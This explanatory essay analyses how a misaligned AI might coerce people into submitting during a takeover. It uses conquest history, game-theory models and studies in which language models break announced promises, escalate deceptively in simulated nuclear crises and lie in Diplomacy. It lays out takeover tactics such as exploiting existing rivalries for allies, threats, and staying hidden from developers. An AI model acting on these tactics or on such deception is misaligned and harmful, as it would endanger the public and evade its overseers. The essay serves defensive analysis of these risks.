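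All four groups had a record before their rapid conquests. Islamic State and its predecessors had murdered policemen and extorted money in Mosul for years before 2014. The Taliban had spent more than a year making deals in villages, HTS had governed much of Idlib since 2017, and many RSF fighters came from militias that had killed civilians in Darfur from 2003. Salamiyah is the best example of a reputation forming quickly, because its leaders acted on a few days' evidence from Aleppo, but they also knew something of how HTS had behaved in Idlib. The famous examples probably also exaggerate how well offers to spare those who submit work, since an advance that stalls at the first town attracts much less attention.

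## Whether an AI could build such a reputation quickly

The Taliban and HTS won quick surrenders partly because people had watched them for years. A new AI system would have no such track record. Some researchers worry that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might try to take power. Such an AI could promise safety or rewards to people and institutions that cooperated early and threaten those that opposed it.

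Nobody has observed an AI building such a reputation. The evidence consists of historical comparisons, the game theorists' models, and experiments with language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude).

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that an AI might not need overwhelming technology to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and destroyed his ships so that they could not retreat. Two years later, he made the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor, Atahualpa, hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about 1,000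 European soldiers.

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and diplomacy can sometimes conquer a much larger one. He thought the conquistadors were especially good at judging when they could get away with breaking their word. He also warned that he was not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

Readers objected that Kokotajlo had underestimated disease, which killed huge numbers of people in the Americas. He replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital. Smallpox also struck Cortés's allies. The objection is stronger for Pizarro, who arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo later read several history books and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

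Another reader asked why small groups do not take over countries more often today, and suggested that powerful states would punish any that tried. The peoples Cortés and Pizarro attacked had no such protectors. Afonso's opponents were better connected, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

The three conquests are better evidence for the value of allies than for that of a reputation. Pizarro accepted a roomful of treasure as Atahualpa's ransom and then had him killed. He still found Inca allies, because many Incas had fought against Atahualpa in the civil war and had a reason to join Pizarro even if they doubted his honesty. An AI might find helpers in the same way, by taking sides in existing quarrels.

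Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Cortes, AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, argues instead that Spain gave its allies large long-term benefits, and that AIs might also keep promises when doing so benefited them. Both accounts are partly right. Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, kept its own government and won special privileges from the Spanish crown. Huejotzingo had also helped him, but in 1560 its council wrote to the king to complain that heavy tribute was ruining the town.

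### What could make it faster

An AI might be able to make its threat frightening almost immediately. In the example where 94 of 100 cities submit, the conqueror has not destroyed anything yet, and a 1 in 100 suspicion that he always destroys those who resist is enough to make them submit. People have been reading stories about ruthless machines for decades, so they could be that suspicious of an AI from the start. An AI would also have far more targets than any khan. If it threatened a million targets one after another and the other numbers stayed the same, only the last six might resist.

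But that example assumes the conqueror can carry out his threat. Suppose a target gains 0.5 if it resists safely and loses 0.5 if it is destroyed. It should then resist an AI that has only a 0.4 chance of being able to hurt it, even if the AI would certainly try. A newly escaped AI with few resources would often be this weak.

Fast news could do more for the promise to spare those who submit. In the example of a garrison weighing reports of safe surrenders, two reports were enough, because each doubled the odds that the attackers always spared those who surrendered. An AI could deal with thousands of people in an afternoon and let them tell others. But it could also forge testimonials, and people would know that. If readers think four in five reports are forged, each one multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, so it takes about 13 to raise the odds as much as two trusted reports would.

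Bargaining with many people at once also has a drawback. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model of linked disputes, having to protect one reputation everywhere can hurt a player when one opponent has a stronger reputation. The loss remains even if all the players are very unlikely to be unyielding, and simulations with three opponents gave a similar result. A government with a firm rule against paying extortion could be the stronger opponent, and a small company facing the same AI might then get better terms than it could alone.

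A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI from one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, whereas a conqueror could not send the same mind to every city. If one copy keeps or breaks a promise, that is some evidence of how all the others would behave. If 10,000 copies each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a promise in a given month, the chance that none of them does is only about 0.37.

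Copies with identical weights can also behave very differently in different situations. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language models in groups of five to play ten rounds of six standard games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who made the least effort, but broke 62 per cent of its announcements in a game where somebody had to volunteer to accept a loss for everyone's benefit. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10 and 99 per cent of its announcements, depending on the game.

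The behavior of one copy of an AI is a fair guide to another's only when the two are in similar situations. For example, a town deciding whether to accept an AI's offer of protection would learn little from the AI's honesty about invoices.

The same experiment gives some evidence that trust can grow quickly. In a game where diners split a restaurant bill, copies of Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second. The trust scores they gave one another rose from 1.0 to 2.9 out of 5 as they became more honest. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of its announcements in each of the game's ten rounds.

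Llama usually announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so its broken announcements left everyone better off. When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted to the end. These games had no human players and no threat of destruction, so they are better evidence of how reliably models keep their word than of whether people would submit to them.

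### Promises that others can check

A conqueror cannot directly show others that he intends to keep a promise, but a computer program can let others read its code. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyzes what this could achieve in games where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator earns 4. Both submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays any other program. Both then earn 3. A player who instead submitted a program that always betrays would be betrayed in return and earn 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

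A program like this would solve the last-target problem, because it would keep its promise even when there were no later targets to impress. The exact-copy rule is fragile, since one extra space in either program's code would stop the two from cooperating. Later researchers designed programs that predict each other's behaviour instead of comparing text.

Verifying a language model's intentions is hard because nobody can reliably read them from its weights. People could test a copy in a simulation of the situation, but the copy might behave well because it recognised the test. They would also have to know that the program they inspected was the one in control, that nobody would rewrite it later, and that no other copy was free to act. The AI would have similar difficulty judging people's intentions, because people have no code to inspect.

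Narrow promises are easier to check. If an AI deposited money with a bank that would release it to the recipient on a fixed date, the recipient would not have to trust the AI's character. The deposit would work like a hostage given by a conqueror to a city, though conquerors almost never gave them. It could guarantee a reward, but it could not stop the AI from doing something worse afterwards.

An AI can also commit itself through moves that others can see. *AI Finds a Way* (2026) describes Diplodocus, a program that Meta built for Gunboat Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players cannot talk. Playing Germany, which is usually a land power, Diplodocus relied mainly on its navy early in the game. An expert player named Zijlstra still avoids that opening because he is uncomfortable "going all in on that alliance". A potential ally could infer the commitment from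 the fleets. But every piece in Diplomacy is visible, whereas an AI outside the game might have resources that nobody else knew about.

### Good behaviour while weak

Many people already rely on AI systems for everyday work. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) compares this to a trust game, in which one player hands over money or effort and the other decides how much to give back. Every useful answer adds to an AI's record of reliability, which it could cite if it later sought power.

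Even a long record of good behavior may be weak evidence that an AI is honest. If a dishonest AI would behave perfectly until it had a chance to take power, its record until then would be the same as an honest AI's, and even a billion good answers would not help people tell the two apart. If the dishonest AI instead gave itself away once in every 1,000 tasks on average, and people would notice when it did, 1,000 tasks without a slip would raise the odds that the AI was honest by a factor of about 2.7.

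Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found that language models behaved differently as the stakes rose. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, declared an intention, and then chose an action that did not have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

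Actions matched the declared intentions about 70 per cent of the time. Gemini managed only 50 per cent, while Claude and GPT-5.2 were in the low to mid 70s. Claude's average concealed a large difference between mild and violent actions:

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | Harsher than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on the escalation scale | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
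| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later. The table probably exaggerates the pattern because it sorts turns by what Claude did, so a turn on which Claude went further than it had announced is more likely to end up in the lower rows. Even so, an opponent who had seen only Claude's mild actions would have expected far more honesty than it got.

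GPT-5.2 changed even more sharply. It won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline but none of its games without one, because opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then announced an escalation that it did not carry out. On the next turn it chose a nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced.

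Twenty-one games are too few to establish fixed personalities, and the different stories that came with the deadlines may also have affected the models. Payne had partly scripted the temperaments of the leaders they played. He also tested the models when they were losing or short of time, which is different from gaining power. Still, the results are a reason not to judge how a system would act in a crisis by how it acts on an ordinary day.

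Other experiments suggest that models often break promises when they have no reputation to protect. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on the same six games. Each game was played only once, so the models, like a conqueror at his last city, had no later encounters in which a reputation could help them. They did not do what they had announced in 56.6 per cent of cases, and most gave no sign in their written reasoning that they knew they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own promises.

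In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate before they move. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that, over eight games per model, the average share of promises broken ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi K2. The figures are preliminary. Diplomacy often rewards betrayal, and some of the broken promises may reflect poor play, because the count includes failures to act.

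*SPIN-Bench* (2025) seems to contradict this, because it found that over 98 per cent of what models proposed in Diplomacy messages fitted their stated objectives. However, it measured whether a message matched the sender's strategy, not whether the sender later kept its promises. A player can make an offer sincerely and abandon it when a better opportunity comes up.

An AI's promise to spare those who submit may be least reliable after it has won. Conquerors often spared people because they wanted taxpayers, craftsmen and recruits, but an AI that could run factories and power stations without human help would have little use for any of them. It would also have no remaining opponents to persuade to surrender, so people who saw this coming would have good reason to doubt its promise even if it had always kept its word.

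### Who is making the offer

An AI can build a reputation only if people know which acts were its own, but an AI that its developers would shut down if they discovered its plans has to stay hidden. Pirates could announce themselves with a black flag because the navy was usually far away. A hidden AI could approach people privately, but none of them would know how it had treated the others, so it would lose very little by cheating them.

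If the public feared an AI, criminals could easily send threats in its name. Let *a* be the chance that a threat really comes from the AI, and suppose that an impostor can neither harm nor protect anyone. In the model of 100 cities, resisting would then be worth *b* − *af*, where *b* is the gain from resisting safely and *f* is the chance that the real AI carries out its threat. If *b* is 0.5, a target that thinks *a* is 0.4 should ignore the threat, no matter how consistently the AI has carried out its past threats.

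The promise to spare those who submit has the same weakness. If a town needs a 0.625 chance of safety before it submits, a message that it thinks has only an even chance of being genuine is not enough. Each new message raises the same doubt, so a longer record does not remove it. A digital signature could show that two messages were signed with the same secret key, but not that the sender was an AI or that it controlled its other copies.

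People can also misjudge whether they are dealing with a machine. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, had participants chat for seven days with a human and a language model, both following instructions for winning trust. Participants came to trust the language model more. Twenty of the 22 could identify the AI, but only after the researchers told them that one of their partners was a machine.

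The experiment shows that an AI can earn a stranger's trust within a week, about as long as Salamiyah's leaders took to decide about HTS. But the participants did not know while chatting that one partner was an AI, and they were not deciding whether to accept protection from something that had threatened them. People may demand far more evidence from an AI openly seeking power.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that language models repaid trust significantly differently from people in repeated trust games. Someone who predicts an AI's behaviour by imagining what a person would do could therefore trust it too much or too little.

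Developers also replace their systems often. With the numbers that made 94 of 100 cities submit, a target is certain to give in only if at least seven targets remain, including itself. If people expect developers to withdraw a system before it has dealt with that many more, its threat becomes much less effective. A promise of lifelong protection is weaker still, because the AI that made it may be gone within a year, and its successor would have a reason to honour it only if it valued its predecessor's reputation. An AI that had already taken power could prevent its own replacement, so this weakness applies mainly to offers it makes beforehand.

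### Whether threats would divide people or unite them

Threats rarely made opponents retreat in Payne's crises. He counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, from alerts to strikes, where he could see the opponent's next move. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those that involved using nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, even the small ones. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices.

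These results count against the idea that a frightening demonstration quickly brings submission. But the opponents were two nuclear powers, each able to hurt the other badly, and neither offered the other safety in return for submitting. A town council facing a much stronger enemy might behave very differently from a language model playing a president.

People may even find a machine's threats more believable than a person's. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggests that nuclear threats are more credible when backed by an automated system, because humans have less control over whether to carry them out. Shakespeare's Henry V used the same argument at Harfleur. But a machine that nobody can stop may also be unable to spare people who give in late.

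An AI that attacked one target to frighten the rest would also warn them while they might still be able to stop it. Governments and companies today can confer within hours, whereas cities on the Mongols' route often had only rumours and no way to plan a joint defence. In the three-city example, a city should resist only if it sees at least an 89 per cent chance that both of the others will, and the cities could more easily become that confident if they could talk to each other.

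Communication could also spread panic. After the sack of Magdeburg, soldiers elsewhere fought more fiercely, but Leipzig surrendered. Much would depend on how much people stood to lose by resisting together. In the three-city example, each city loses 10 if all three resist and 20 if it submits. Resisting an AI might mean switching off systems that hospitals and banks rely on. If that raised the loss from joint resistance to 25, each city would do better to submit even if it was certain the others would resist. A society that can manage without the AI for a few weeks is therefore much harder to coerce.

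### What would weaken the offer

Potential targets could agree in advance to refuse such offers and to help any member that suffers for refusing. The three-city example shows how much this might change. A city that resists alone loses 100. If the others promise to rebuild what it loses, so that its own loss falls to *L*, it should resist when the chance that both of the others resist is above

(*L* − 20) ÷ (*L* − 10).

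The members could also agree on a penalty, *d*, for anyone who submits. With no compensation, the required chance would be (80 − *d*) ÷ 90.

| What the cities agree beforehand | Chance needed that both others resist |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 |
| Help that cuts a lone resister's loss to 50 | 0.75 |
| Help that cuts it to 25 | 0.33 |
| A penalty of 40 for submitting | 0.44 |

If help brought the loss below 20, a city would do better to resist, no matter what the other cities did. For an institution facing an AI, useful help might include backups, spare equipment and staff who can do the work by hand. The city also has to believe the help will come, because if it expects its allies not to keep their promise, the top row of the table applies again.

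Penalties are easier to arrange. Pompey threatened senators who stayed in Rome, and Stalin threatened the families of soldiers who surrendered. The serious disadvantage is that people who give in to the enemy despite such threats have every reason to hide it, and afterwards they have nowhere else to go.

If institutions told one another when an AI approached them, it would be easier to see how many had refused. Suppose an AI threatens 100 institutions but can attack only five. If five refuse, it can punish them all. If 20 refuse, each faces a one in four chance of attack. In general, if the AI can attack *K* targets and *m* refuse, the chance is *K* ÷ *m*. Refusing is the better choice when that chance is below *b*, which means when *m* is greater than *K* ÷ *b*. With *K* at 5 and *b* at 0.5, more than ten institutions have to refuse for refusal to be the better choice. An AI with many copies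 might be able to attack hundreds of targets, and then many more would have to refuse together.

Reports of threats that the AI did not carry out would be particularly valuable, because in Kreps and Wilson's model a conqueror who relents once can no longer frighten anyone. Reports that described only the attacks would help the AI by publicizing its threat.

A reporting system also has to separate real approaches from false alarms. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tried using a small language model to spot deceptive messages in Diplomacy. When the researchers asked the model whether each message was deceptive, it flagged nearly half of them, too many for a useful warning. They then tried a stricter method, comparing the moves a message proposed with the moves a Diplomacy program predicted. People judging an AI's offer could do something similar by asking what the AI would gain by keeping its word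 after they had complied.

Institutions that had already accepted a secret offer would be the least likely to report the next one, because reporting it would expose them. Schelling's example of a library amnesty suggests letting them come forward without punishment. But if everyone knew about the amnesty beforehand, accepting the AI's first offer would be less risky. Limiting the amnesty to people who report an approach within a few days would reduce that problem and bring in the warning while others could still use it.
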